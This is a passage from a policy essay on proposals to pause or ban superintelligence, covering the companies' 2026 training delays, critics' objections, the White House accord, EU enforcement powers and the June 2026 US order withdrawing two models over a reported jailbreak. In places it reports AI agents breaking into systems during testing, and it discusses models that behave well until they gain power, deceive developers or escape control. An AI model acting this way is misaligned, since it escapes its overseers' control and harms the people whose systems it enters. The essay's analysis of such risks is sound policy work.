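The next pause did not meet that standard either. In September, OpenAI stopped training and testing its most capable models after a series of security incidents. In one of them, according to InfoCom, an agent got access to a public chatbot during a training task. The company said it would resume only when it was confident in its additional safeguards, the Associated Press reported. The end of the pause therefore depended on a condition rather than a date, but OpenAI itself would judge when it had met that condition.

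Anthropic then slowed down even though, by its own account, no incident had occurred. It postponed pretraining, the first and longest stage of training, for its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026) reports that it also paused the general release of new frontier models. The company adopted its own waiting period too, though this lasts only 14 days and exempts safety work. Global News' *Anthropic looks to put ‘speed limit’ on AI improving itself, CEO says* reports that the delay let the company move staff to security and monitoring, and find and fix more than 18,000 security issues in its internal systems. This gives a concrete answer to Amodei's old question about what to do with extra time, but it also suggests that the company had been putting off a lot of work.

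The companies say all this put them at a disadvantage. OpenAI cited the competitive disadvantage in arguing for common standards, because it could not know whether other laboratories were taking similar care. Amodei called six weeks "substantial" in an industry where the leading American companies are seldom more than a few months apart. According to *Same Song, New Ticker*, a critical blog post by Tech Trenches, he wrote in October that Anthropic had probably lost much of a lead of several months by holding back the Mythos model from February to June.

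Investors did not seem to mind the delay. Anthropic had listed its shares on 19 November, and WPXI reported that they rose 15.9 per cent on the day of the second essay. Index funds were due to buy the stock that day, so nobody can tell how much of the rise was due to the delay.

Tech Trenches also objects that outsiders can't check the delay, because Anthropic is the only source for both the original date and the new one. The company told investors in October, before it listed, that it was delaying pretraining by more than a month. The blog accepts that the schedule probably changed, since a false statement in a prospectus carries legal risk. But Anthropic still released new versions of its Fable and Mythos models on 9 November. Embedded evaluators could confirm such a delay, although thezvi writes that the companies have not given them the full access they promised.

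A delay can also hurt a company without gaining the world much time. Lifland estimates that the six-week postponement of pretraining puts off dangerous abilities by a median of only 2 to 3 days, though he thinks that figure is slightly too low. Anthropic's researchers keep working during the wait, so much of the progress they would have made goes into the next model anyway. The 14-day wait would delay the full automation of AI research by about two weeks if the company kept to it throughout a period of rapid AI self-improvement.

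### The same destination

People who want a ban object that slowing down still leads to superintelligence, and that a delay of a few months helps little if nobody knows how to control it. Lifland doesn't think researchers are only a year or two from knowing how to align it, and expects that making the risk very small would take many years. Since the American lead over China is far shorter than that, he wants the United States to pause AI research as soon as possible, partly to show China that it is serious, and then try very hard to negotiate an international slowdown. If that failed and China was determined to race, he would want the United States to resume, but as slowly as it could without losing.

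Amodei answers that the risk depends on how people build AI, so time spent on better methods makes the AI they eventually build safer. This is plausible for the faults of current models, but for superintelligence it depends on how hard alignment turns out to be.

A slowdown with real conditions could become a permanent stop. If a company may not cross a threshold until it can monitor its models, it will never cross if it never learns to monitor them. Altman and Brockman accept this, at least in principle, writing that they "would rather never build superintelligence" than surrender humanity's control over its future. But OpenAI's proposal, like the October 2025 statement, doesn't settle who would judge whether developers had met its conditions. Without an outside judge, a company under commercial pressure can always conclude that it has done enough. Semafor reported that Anthropic had already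 dropped an earlier pledge to pause.

### Who gains from going slower

Others suspect that the leading companies want a slowdown because they are leading. When Anthropic said in June that the world should have the option of a temporary pause, the blogger Manton (2026), in *Anthropic self-improvement, pause*, remarked that a pause is convenient for a company whose billions of dollars in revenue would continue while its competitors stood still. Brivael Le Pogam, co-founder of the AI video company Argil, thinks rules aimed at laboratories that can afford many lawyers would let those laboratories write them and shut everyone else out, according to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026). In China, the state-run Global Times accused Amodei of seeking to preserve an American monopoly, as Alberto notes.

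The suspicion fits some measures better than others. A freeze on all new models would protect whichever company already had the best one and the most customers. Compulsory tests and embedded evaluators cost roughly the same for small and large developers, so they burden small ones more. A waiting period, by contrast, applies only to models that advance the frontier. The leader has to wait while a company six months behind can keep using its own latest model, so the gap between them should narrow.

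Jeremy Howard, an AI researcher, would go further. In a comment quoted by Willison (2026), he suggests that the laboratory with the top-ranked model should agree not to use it for frontier AI research, while everyone else has access to it. He doesn't want to slow self-improvement and would rather open it up to everybody. But he argues that a company sincerely worried about it could start by restraining itself, whereas Anthropic was keeping its best model for its own research. The 14-day wait that Anthropic adopted in November addresses a small part of his objection, but after two weeks the company can use its new model as before.

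A company can profit from a rule that is also good for everyone else, so the profit motive doesn't show whether the rule is good. But it is a reason for someone other than the companies to set the length of the wait and decide which models it covers. Amodei would give much of that power to a government agency. Le Pogam considers this the plan's weakest point, because Amodei writes at length about aligning AI but says nothing about aligning the officials who could switch it off.

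## The case against councils and bans

Le Pogam's complaint about the officials who could switch AI off is one of several objections to councils and bans, and critics often raise them together. Some say a global ban could never happen because rival powers would refuse to bind themselves. Others doubt that the danger is serious enough to justify a ban, or fear any authority strong enough to stop AI everywhere. Some people who share much of the worry about AI think the American bill goes too far. These objections need different answers, and they sometimes conflict. For example, an agreement that no major power will sign is unlikely to create an authority strong enough to stop AI everywhere.

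### Why rivals might refuse

Three months after the pause letter of March 2023, Adam Thierer (2023) called proposals for a worldwide AI regulator "both unwise and unlikely to work". He was writing in *Existential Risks and Global Governance Issues Around AI and Robotics*, a paper for the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank in Washington. He thinks bans and pauses are futile because many countries would never give up AI capabilities while their adversaries were building them. A government that froze its own AI might avoid the dangers of that AI but face a new one from a hostile state that hadn't stopped.

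Thierer's main example is "killer robots", weapons that can choose and attack targets without a person's decision. They ought to be easier to ban than superintelligence, because a drone is a physical object that people can track, and Thierer thinks everyone would agree that the worst scenarios are catastrophic. Campaigners have sought a treaty against fully autonomous weapons since 2013. Yet Russia has said it would not comply with a ban, the United States prefers a code of conduct, and Australia, Israel and the UK also oppose a ban. Thierer compares this to the 1997 treaty against land mines, which more than 30 countries refused to sign, including the United States, China, Russia and India.

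When governments do agree, the text tends to be vague. In February 2023, more than 60 countries, including the United States and China, endorsed a statement on military AI. It stressed human oversight but also warned that adopting AI too slowly might put a country at a military disadvantage, so each government could read it to suit its own plans.

Thierer expects AI to be harder to control than weapons. Nuclear inspectors look for uranium and centrifuges, which are scarce and have few other uses. AI needs data and computing power, which are easy to get and have countless legitimate uses. Governments were also paying for more computing. He notes that on the day the pause letter came out, the British government published an AI policy meant to "turbocharge growth", and it had recently promised £900 million for AI research computing, including a supercomputer. Developers who disliked the rules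 at home could move to a more welcoming country. Governments might also sign a treaty and break it, as the Soviet Union did when it signed the 1972 convention against biological weapons and then secretly developed them on a huge scale.

He acknowledges that the number of nuclear weapons fell from more than 63,000 in the 1980s to under 14,000. But he says nobody can tell how much of the fall was due to treaties and how much to the cost of the weapons, and he thinks material costs would not hold back software. His point about software holds better for copying a finished model than for training a new one at the frontier.

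Enforcement could also start conflicts. If the UN couldn't agree to act against a country, a few states might act on their own, as the United States and Israel probably did with Stuxnet, a computer virus that sabotaged Iran's uranium enrichment. The virus also infected computers outside Iran, and inspectors still reportedly found traces of nearly weapons-grade uranium at an Iranian site in early 2023. MIRI's draft treaty, which would let members disrupt AI projects in countries outside the agreement, carries the same risk of conflict.

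The comparison with killer robots has a weakness. Governments want autonomous weapons because they expect to control them and win with them. Ban supporters believe nobody could control a superintelligence, so the country that built it would lose along with everyone else. Leaders who came to believe this would have a selfish reason to stop, which they don't have with autonomous weapons. If they don't believe it, Thierer is probably right about how they will behave. His prediction therefore depends heavily on what governments think the danger is, and on the record of past treaties, some of which worked better than his examples.

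### Whether AI is a "normal" technology

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, doubt that "superintelligence" as usually described is a coherent idea. They set out their view in *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute in April 2025. They use "normal" to mean comparable to electricity or the internet, which changed most of life, but over decades and with people in charge.

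Their argument begins with the difference between inventing a method and changing the world with it. Researchers find a better way to train models, companies turn it into products, people start using them, and organisations gradually rearrange their work to benefit. The early stages can go very fast while the last goes very slowly. Electricity hardly showed up in productivity figures for nearly 40 years after Thomas Edison opened his first central power station, because the gains came only when factory owners redesigned their buildings and the way people worked in them. In August 2024, 40 per cent of American adults used generative AI, but it took up only 0.5 to 3.5 per cent of working hours.

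Adoption is slower still where mistakes are dangerous. Epic, a health software company, had a tool for predicting sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. It looked accurate in the company's tests, but in hospitals it missed two-thirds of cases. It relied partly on whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics. Narayanan and Kapoor think failures like this make hospitals, airlines and their regulators cautious, which limits how quickly AI can take over important decisions.

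Narayanan and Kapoor accept that AI's capabilities will probably keep increasing indefinitely, but they distinguish capability from power, by which they mean the ability to change one's surroundings. People who fear superintelligence assume that a capable enough system will gain power whatever anyone does, so they concentrate on giving it the right goals. Narayanan and Kapoor would instead concentrate on keeping power away from it. An organisation can limit each system to the access its job requires, monitor what it does, and install automatic cut-offs like those that halt trading when a market falls too fast.

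Narayanan and Kapoor describe a robot told to fetch paperclips from a shop as quickly as possible. If it ignored traffic laws or stole the paperclips, its owners would shut it down and redesign it, long before anyone trusted a similar system with something important. A system that behaved well only until it had enough power would be harder to catch. They call this an engineering problem, and note that developers can examine a model's internals and use other AI to detect deception. Amodei estimates that people understand about 3 per cent of what happens inside models, which suggests that much of this engineering remains to be done.

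Narayanan and Kapoor call catastrophic misalignment a speculative risk, meaning that the risk might turn out to be zero and research could help to show whether it is. An asteroid called YR4 posed the same kind of risk. In early 2025, astronomers gave it about a 2 per cent chance of hitting the Earth in 2032, but it was either on course to hit or it wasn't, and further measurements settled the question. A 10 per cent chance of nuclear war within a decade is different, because it depends mostly on events that haven't happened yet.

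They also reject figures like the 10 per cent chance of extinction that Scher and colleagues call unacceptable. An insurer can count past car accidents and a poker player can calculate the odds, but nobody has records of past AI catastrophes or a precise model of one. This is a fair criticism of the numbers, but it doesn't show that the risk is small. Someone who cannot estimate a risk has no more basis for dismissing it than for calling it 10 per cent.

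Yann LeCun, a pioneer of modern AI and formerly Meta's chief AI scientist, calls large language models "not a viable path" to human-level intelligence, according to Alliancy's *For Yann Le Cun, LLMs will not lead to human intelligence* (2026). If he is right, stopping companies from training larger language models would hold back useful products without preventing superintelligence, which would have to come from some other design. But his claim is only about language models, so it doesn't show that whatever replaces them will be safe.

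### How the predictions have held up

The economic part of Narayanan and Kapoor's forecast has done fairly well so far. In *The Big Question Lurking Beneath the AI Debate*, the journalist Derek Thompson (2026) asked whether AI is normal. Narayanan and Kapoor replied in May 2026 with the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention*. According to their reply, Thompson agreed with them about jobs. American economic growth had been about average, unemployment was below 5 per cent, and employment and wages were rising even in some occupations that seemed vulnerable to AI.

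Young workers may be an exception. Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen reported in August 2026 that employment among 22- to 25-year-olds in the jobs most exposed to AI was 19 per cent below that of their peers, although they too found no widespread displacement. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that the economy would take years to absorb new methods however fast they improved, so METR's estimate that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as a year earlier weakens their case less than it may seem.

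But slow adoption doesn't make a technology safe. In *AI is Not Normal Technology*, the blogger oliviahelens grants that Narayanan and Kapoor are probably closer to right than wrong about the labour market in 2035, but thinks AI could change what it means to be human more than any earlier technology. Someone can doubt that AI is a normal technology without supporting a ban. *AI is not normal technology* argues that the West must keep control of AI's direction and not slow its defences while adversaries build better means of attack.

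Slow adoption also gives little protection against criminals. As Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledge in their reply to Thompson, an attacker doesn't have to wait for an organisation to reorganise its work. In 2025 they thought automated tools for finding software flaws tended to favour defenders, who can test their own systems before anyone attacks them. By May 2026 they were warning that AI might change this, and that schools, hospitals, power grids and small government agencies were at real risk.

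The break-ins of 2026 happened during testing, which counts against another of their claims, that AI's risks come mainly from deployment rather than development. The paperclip example holds up somewhat better, since developers did notice the bad behaviour, stop some of their work and add safeguards, but only after the models had gained access to real systems.

Narayanan and Kapoor also made two testable predictions. They expected that AI would not do meaningfully better than trained humans at forecasting events such as elections, or at persuading people to act against their own interests. In June 2026, Hackenburg and colleagues reported in *AI systems out-persuade expert humans* that AI had beaten debate champions and was nearly three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising real donations. This is evidence against the idea that people are already about as persuasive as anyone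 can be. It doesn't quite refute the prediction, because Narayanan and Kapoor had in mind persuading someone to do something dangerous, and had pointed out in 2025 that people often give to charity voluntarily.

Their most important claim in the debate over bans is that ordinary controls can keep a far more capable AI from gaining power. This claim is untested because nobody has built such an AI.

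### The danger of the enforcer

An authority that could stop AI development anywhere would need to know what everyone with enough computing power was doing. Thierer discusses the most explicit version of this idea, which comes from the philosopher Nick Bostrom. Bostrom suggested surveillance and policing that could intercept destructive projects before anyone completed them. He accepts that this would bring serious dangers but suggests that they may be worth accepting to save humanity.

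Thierer doubts that surveillance of AI research would save humanity. He argues that no system could cover every place where someone might do risky research, and that rogue states would ignore it. Surveillance would also discourage useful work, because good and bad uses of robots rely on largely the same science, and inspectors would have to watch all of it. Governments could also use the system to control communication and movement, and Thierer quotes another writer's remark that "global totalitarianism is its own existential risk".

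These dangers are probably worst under a partly effective ban. Such a ban might lead to close monitoring of people inside its member countries and still not stop a determined government outside them.

In a Technology Liberation Front blog post summarizing his study, Thierer recalls that in 1951 the philosopher Bertrand Russell predicted human life would end before the close of the century unless the world united under a single government with a monopoly on the major weapons of war. No such government appeared, and humanity survived. Thierer is right that a world government would have had dangers of its own. But humanity's survival is weak evidence that the danger Russell saw was small, since it could also have survived a large danger by luck.

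Narayanan and Kapoor are more concerned with what governments might do at home. They regard an intervention as more extraordinary, and so in need of stronger justification, the more it restricts people because of harms that haven't happened, restricts people who aren't responsible for the harm, and bypasses the normal process of making law. The congressional bill clearly does the first. It doesn't do the third, because Congress would have to pass it. Whether it does the second depends on which danger it is meant to prevent. If a terrorist misuses a model, its developer is at most indirectly responsible, but a company that builds a system it can't control has created the danger itself.

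Narayanan and Kapoor also expect controls to grow. Open-weight models are only months behind the best closed ones, so a government that wants to keep a dangerous capability from the public would have to restrict open models as well as the most advanced closed ones, license releases, and perhaps decide whether researchers could move abroad. Narayanan and Kapoor want supporters of such controls to say in advance where they would stop. Otherwise, they expect each new technology with both good and harmful uses to prompt similar demands, and the government's extra powers to become permanent.

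Opponents of councils and bans cite American controls on encryption, the software that keeps messages and payments secret, as a warning. Fearing that encryption would help criminals, the federal government restricted exports, proposed a way for officials to read private communications, and opened a criminal investigation of a programmer who had released encryption software. Court rulings and executive action eventually undid the restrictions, and encryption now protects online banking and shopping. The example is a good one for tools that people might misuse, but less helpful for deciding about a system that might act by itself.

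In their 2025 essay, Narayanan and Kapoor also argue that a liberal state should not limit people's freedom because of controversial beliefs that reasonable people can reject. Supporters of a ban can reply that a company building superintelligence exposes everyone, without their permission, to a danger that many reasonable people refuse to accept. We can't tell from the principle alone whether the restriction or the exposure is worse.

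The strength of these worries depends on the proposal. Anyone who took control of MAGIC, the proposed single laboratory, would gain enormous power. MIRI's treaty would not give anyone a superintelligence, and its inspectors would mostly watch large data centres, though it would also restrict what thousands of specialists could study. A licensing body might come to serve the companies it licenses, or a government could use the body to punish a company it disliked.

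### Too permanent and too broad

Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and prominent critic of the AI industry, told the Senate in 2023 that the United States needed an AI agency, and he still thinks so. He also thinks a temporary pause, perhaps of several years, may be necessary. But in *The new Sanders-Casar Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, Marcus (2026) opposed the bill on the day its sponsors announced it.

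Marcus calls the proposal a permanent, unilateral ban on all research into superhuman AI, and thinks it would guarantee that the United States fell behind. He also considers it naive about how hard it is to measure AI's abilities, and fears that authoritarians could "play games with the rules". He thinks it focuses too much on hypothetical dangers, such as an AI that plans to disempower humanity, and neglects the harms AI is causing now. Marcus was responding to the announcement, so some of what he found too broad may have been the "match or exceed" wording, which the sponsors replaced before introducing the bill.

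Marcus recommends wording by Anthony Aguirre, a co-founder of the Future of Life Institute, as a better model for a pause. It would let developers keep working on narrow tools, and on systems well below the current frontier in programming, hacking and autonomy. They could build systems with greater combined intelligence, generality and autonomy only after showing "with high assurance to a capable independent authority" that they had sufficient alignment, control and oversight. Marcus likes this because having a standard to meet gives companies a reason to do the research.

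In the short run, Aguirre's wording might be no milder than the bill. If nobody can yet demonstrate that a more capable system is under control, the leading developers would have to stop immediately, just as they would under the pause. But Congress would have to pass another law to lift its ban on superintelligence, whereas under Aguirre's rule the authority could give permission to a developer with good enough evidence. This is an improvement for anyone who thinks alignment can be solved, provided the authority is competent and honest.

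Aguirre's wording does not by itself address Marcus's other main complaint. An American law that used it would still bind only developers under American jurisdiction, so foreign competitors could continue.

### What the critics would do instead

None of these critics wants AI to go entirely unregulated. A review on Jotwell, where legal scholars discuss each other's work, points out that Narayanan and Kapoor's argument doesn't extend to laws on present harms such as deepfakes and misinformation. Narayanan and Kapoor would mostly regulate how people use AI, one sector at a time, and would also require developers of high-stakes systems to be open about them. They cite Cruise, a self-driving car company that took more risks than its rival Waymo and fell behind, in large part because it lost its licence to operate.

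They prefer rules on use because a model often cannot tell whether a request is harmful. Suppose someone asks a model for a friendly, persuasive email to an office worker. That person might be selling printers or trying to steal a password, and the email could be nearly the same. A model that refused all such requests would be useless to honest people. Email filters and browser warnings can stop a fraudulent message whether a person or a machine wrote it.

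Liability would make companies pay for the harm they cause. Thierer includes product liability and negligence among the principles that could assign responsibility for AI systems. Narayanan and Kapoor warn, however, that it can be hard to prove what caused a harm and that fear of lawsuits may discourage useful work. Liability also gives companies too little reason to prevent the largest disasters, since no company can pay more than it is worth.

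Narayanan and Kapoor rely most on resilience, the capacity to take a shock and recover. Their May 2026 essay recommends using AI to look for weaknesses in the computer systems of schools, hospitals, power grids and small businesses, and paying security experts to report flaws. For biological weapons, they would improve the screening of orders for synthetic biological material, track dangerous materials, and ask trusted experts to try making dangerous compounds with AI's help to find the gaps. These measures would also help against human attackers, and would still help if someone stole or leaked a model, whereas a system that relied on keeping models scarce could fail all at once.

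But resilience needs money from legislators, cooperation between agencies, and action by thousands of organisations. Narayanan and Kapoor admit that the American government's record on this has been "underwhelming". That is a problem for their argument, because critics who call a ban unrealistic need an alternative that governments will carry out. Still, an incomplete defence could protect some hospitals, while a treaty without the United States or China would do very little.

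Thierer puts more trust in professional norms. Engineering and standards bodies such as the IEEE have written ethical guidelines for AI, and the US National Institute of Standards and Technology has published a voluntary framework for managing AI risks. He would also consider an international body, modelled on the IAEA or the International Civil Aviation Organization, that promoted good practice, audited systems and gave developers seals of approval. He objects to a global regulator with compulsory powers, so he might accept some of the weaker councils that Ho and colleagues describe.

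Thierer considers constant communication the most important step. He wants governments to work out an AI equivalent of the direct teletype link that the White House and the Kremlin had during the Cold War to reduce the risk of war. He also wants small groups of countries to cooperate where the UN is too slow. He would keep some narrowly targeted export controls, and he wants the United States to match its adversaries' capabilities in the meantime.

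### When there is no second attempt

Ban supporters reply that all of this works only for accidents people can recover from. Thierer himself quotes Bostrom's view that existential risks can't be handled by trial and error. After an accident, a court can award damages and an engineering body can rewrite its guidelines, but nobody could do either if a superintelligence had permanently taken control. This is why Scher and colleagues treat superintelligence as an exception among dangerous technologies.

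Narayanan and Kapoor would answer that good defences stop an accident from growing that large. An AI that escaped from its developer would still have to break into well-protected networks, and would have trouble ordering dangerous materials from suppliers who screened their customers. This seems a reasonable hope for a system somewhat better than human hackers, but if the system were better than every defender at everything, the hope would depend on whether people and their weaker AI could still keep up.

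Some of Narayanan and Kapoor's proposals would help whichever side is right. They put early warning systems, incident reports and protection for whistleblowers in this group, and someone who wants a ban could support all three. Other measures, such as encouraging open models and having several competing regulators, would help if AI is a normal technology but might make a superintelligence harder to control. Narayanan and Kapoor would go ahead with these cautiously and be ready to change course if AI developed differently than they expect. A government could reorganise its regulators in a year or two, but changing course on open models would be harder because it cannot recall a model that thousands of people have already downloaded.

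## Whether a council can restrain AI developers

Some critics of AI councils argue that developers would ignore a council or take it over. Others argue that a council strong enough to stop a developer would also be strong enough to abuse its power. Events in 2026, mostly in the United States, provided evidence for both arguments.

### Councils inside companies

Google DeepMind has an AGI Safety Council, led by Shane Legg, one of the company's founders. In April 2025, the company described the council's job as analysing risks and recommending safety measures. Such a council can presumably see models and plans that outsiders can't, and raise a problem while a model is still in training. But a recommendation has no effect until a manager accepts it, and the managers are also trying to keep up with OpenAI and Anthropic. Outsiders have little way of knowing how often the council has advised a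 delay, or what happened when it did.

A published policy is easier to check because people can see when the company changes it. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy included a pledge to pause development if the company lacked adequate safeguards. The version in effect from 24 February 2026 dropped it. According to Semafor, Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. The new policy relies instead on published plans for safety work and reports on risk.

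Amodei says the leading American companies are seldom more than a few months apart. If so, none of them may ever have the significant lead that a pause now requires. Anthropic postponed training in November, so the weaker policy didn't rule out slowing down, but it left the decision entirely to the company.

OpenAI's record is less clear. Its Preparedness team assessed whether models posed catastrophic risks and designed ways to contain them. In August 2026, the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded the team at the end of July, weeks after the attack on Hugging Face. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI preparedness team*, repeated the report for The Next Web and added that an OpenAI spokesperson had denied it, but the Financial Times did not withdraw its report. The spokesperson said the team still existed and that the research leaders for cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and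 AI self-improvement reported to Saachi Jain, the head of safety.

Separate senior staff now handle separate dangers. That could work well, since an expert on biological viruses doesn't need to be an expert on malware. Constantin objects that no single team now has an overview of all the dangers. Jain may have one, but whether that is enough depends on her staff and her authority to stop a release.

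OpenAI has broken up a safety team before. According to Bilge (2026), in *Nobody Is Prepared for Superintelligent AI*, a post for ControlAI, the company formed its Superalignment team in July 2023 and promised it 20 per cent of its computing power over four years, but the team lasted less than a year.

Bilge also points out that OpenAI's framework requires it to halt development of a model with "critical" hacking abilities. The rule is weaker than this suggests, because the halt lasts only until OpenAI has specified safeguards suited to that level. On 1 September, after pausing some training to improve security, OpenAI named GPT-6 Astra its first model at the critical level. It began releasing Astra two days later, with the most advanced hacking abilities unavailable to the public. The framework seems to have affected what OpenAI did, but OpenAI itself judged the model's level, chose the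 safeguards and decided that they were good enough.

In *The Path for Federal Frontier AI Governance*, Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group that wants binding federal rules, makes the broader accusation that over two years each of the three leading developers "walked back or worked around its own safety commitments", with no outside standard to prevent it. Anthropic's change of policy clearly fits this description. Whether the Preparedness team's case does depends on which account of it is right.

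### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026, President Trump and six technology executives signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The executives came from Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia. Satya Nadella of Microsoft attended the meeting but didn't sign, according to Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord*. The one-page document has four layers:

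1. Each company monitors its models' abilities and alignment during training and deployment, and makes sure that they don't hack into other systems.
2. An internal team checks that these controls work.
3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator checks them again.
4. An independent committee of the board receives the reports and makes sure that the company fixes any problems.

Nobody can enforce the accord in court, though Trump called it "morally binding". According to Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, it creates no new regulatory requirements. Business Standard's *US AI accord* reports that it also names no common auditor or testing method. Each company can therefore presumably choose its own auditor and agree on the tests with it.

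The auditor's job is also narrow. According to The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026), the auditor assesses whether the controls are "operating as intended", and the company decides what the controls are intended to do. Suppose a company wants its filter to block 90 per cent of requests for help with hacking, and the filter blocks 91 per cent. The auditor can truthfully report that the filter works as intended, even if the other 9 per cent are enough to bring down a hospital's network. The report then goes to the board, but nothing in the four layers obliges the board to delay a release or tell the government.

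The accord covers training and leaves open the possibility of turning the four layers into law. Trump also said he was considering a ten-member committee to oversee AI safety, but didn't say who would be on it or what it could do.

### The European Commission's powers

The European Commission, the EU's executive, can enforce rules on AI companies without their consent. The EU's AI Act has imposed duties on makers of general-purpose models since August 2025, and the Commission has been able to enforce them since 2 August 2026. The Act presumes that a model poses a "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations, the same threshold as in the congressional bill. The maker of such a model must test it, reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect it from theft.

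The Commission can demand documents and examine a model itself or through outside experts. If it finds a serious risk, it can require the company to reduce that risk, or to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. It can fine a company up to 3 per cent of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. A company with a turnover of €50 billion could owe up to €1.5 billion. The company can ask the EU's Court of Justice to review the fine.

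These powers have gaps. They mostly cover models that companies offer in Europe, so a model that a company uses only in its own American offices may largely escape them. Models on the European market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply. By early December 2026 the Commission had held its enforcement powers for only four months, too short a time to judge how willing it is to use the strongest of them against a leading developer.

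### The American restrictions of June 2026

In June 2026, the American government took two models off the market even though it had no comparable law. Early that month, Trump signed an executive order that let developers give the government new models to examine for up to 30 days.

On 12 June, the Commerce Department sent Anthropic a letter ordering it to cut off every foreign national's access to its two newest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The order applied inside and outside the United States and included Anthropic's own employees. Rozenshtein (2026) explains in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* that Anthropic couldn't reliably sort its users by nationality, so it shut off both models for everyone within hours.

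The government was worried about a jailbreak, a way of getting a model to ignore its safeguards. Amazon, which invests in Anthropic and supplies it with computing power, had reportedly demonstrated one on Fable. David Sacks, a former White House adviser on AI, said that the jailbreak could produce a working cyber weapon and that Anthropic had refused to fix it or withdraw the model. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) gives a very different account, in which the demonstration turned up a few minor, known flaws that other public models could also find. Outsiders could hardly tell who was right, because the letter gave no details of the danger and Anthropic had received the evidence only verbally.

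The legal basis was export control. The department can privately notify a company, in an "is informed" letter, that it needs a licence for certain exports. The requirement takes effect at once, with no public consultation. The department had used these letters to block sales of advanced chips to China, but never before to control access to an AI model.

Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* finds several problems with the letter's legal basis. The letter cited a rule on military-intelligence uses in certain countries, including Russia, China and Venezuela, but the order covered people from every country. It also cited a law that allows temporary controls on emerging technology. Neither the rule nor the law clearly establishes that using a model counts as exporting it.

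Under American rules, releasing controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States can count as an export to that person's country. But someone who asks Fable a question receives only an answer, not the model's weights or code. The government could argue that a rival might collect enough answers to train a similar model, a method called distillation. The Harvard Law Review essay responds by comparing this to ordinary software. Programmers can, with difficulty, work out a program's source code from the version a computer runs, yet the rules don't treat giving a foreigner that version as an export of this kind.

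In January, the House of Representatives had passed a bill to extend export controls to remote access, which suggests that many legislators didn't think existing law covered it. Rozenshtein, writing before the letter became public, thought the legal theory was at least plausible. The later essay called the legal backing "novel and uncertain". A lawsuit filed on 23 June challenged the order on similar grounds.

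The restrictions lasted 18 days. On 26 June the government let some trusted American organisations use Mythos 5 again, and on 30 June it lifted the controls on both models. Fable returned to users worldwide the next day. According to The Indian Express' *Anthropic set to restore Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026), Anthropic agreed in exchange to look for security risks, report malicious activity and work with the government on releases of future models. The restrictions therefore gave officials some influence over later models.

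OpenAI had meanwhile held back its new model, GPT-5.6, at the government's request. The request was formally voluntary, but OpenAI had just seen what happened to Anthropic. The Straits Times' *OpenAI defers public roll-out of GPT‑5.6* reports that only a small group of vetted partners got access at first, and that OpenAI shared their details with the authorities. Altman reportedly told staff that the government would approve access "customer by customer" (McNeal, 2026, *Trump administration gets OpenAI to slow-track new model release over security concerns*). In public, he said he had no objection to extensive safety testing but didn't like the government "picking the customers".

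The order also showed customers abroad that the American government could switch off a product they relied on. Lawfare reported that Sakana, a Japanese AI company, advertised a model as offering "frontier capability without the risk of export controls". Palantir, an American defence contractor, advised customers to use open-weight models so that they could "control their fate". If many customers take this advice, abrupt restrictions will have led them to use models that no regulator can withdraw.

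### What critics made of the restrictions

The order drew objections from people who disagree about regulation. Juan Londoño of the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, opposes requiring approval for AI models the way the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) approves medicines. He expects an AI version of the FDA to serve the big companies or punish those that politicians dislike. But in *The White House’s Approach to Frontier AI* (2026), he argues that the government's actions in June might be worse. The FDA must decide on technical grounds, under powers that Congress has defined, whereas Anthropic had to negotiate in private to get its models back.

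Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* takes nearly the opposite view of licensing, arguing that truly dangerous models probably do need government oversight. But it calls Washington's action "the worst version" of a licensing system, because the decision was arbitrary and came after the model's release. Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) objects that nobody, including the administration, knew what a company had to do to get permission.

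Anthropic objected that no developer can yet prevent every jailbreak, so applying the same standard to everyone would halt essentially all new releases of frontier models. The government didn't do that. It reportedly had no plans to restrict other models with comparable hacking abilities, so the order fell short of the general halt that a supporter of a ban might want. The administration had been in a long dispute with Anthropic, and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth celebrated the order as proof that the Pentagon had been right to drop the company. He may have been speaking only for himself, but without a published standard, nobody could rule out that the order was a punishment.

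These events make it hard to argue that nobody can restrain AI developers. A single letter forced a leading company to withdraw its newest models in an evening. But the order did not stop Anthropic's American staff from working on the models, and it did not cover training new ones, so it would have offered little protection against a system that was dangerous inside the laboratory.

### How an industry-funded body could lose its independence

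Regulatory capture happens when a regulator comes to serve the firms it regulates, and it doesn't require bribery. Suppose the United States sets up the testing body that Hassabis proposes, modelled on the industry-funded organisation that oversees brokers. Five AI companies pay for it, and the largest provides a third of its $200 million budget.

The first pressure is financial. If the largest company withheld its share of the funding, the director could lose a third of the staff, and the director knows this even if the company never threatens it. Nguyen and colleagues compare the arrangement to the credit-rating agencies before the 2008 financial crisis, which collected fees from the companies whose bonds they rated.

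The comparison fits the White House accord better than it fits a single national body. A company unhappy with its rating could try another agency, and an AI company that hires its own auditor could switch auditors. A national body with compulsory powers has no competitors for a developer to switch to, though the developer could still lobby to cut the body's budget.

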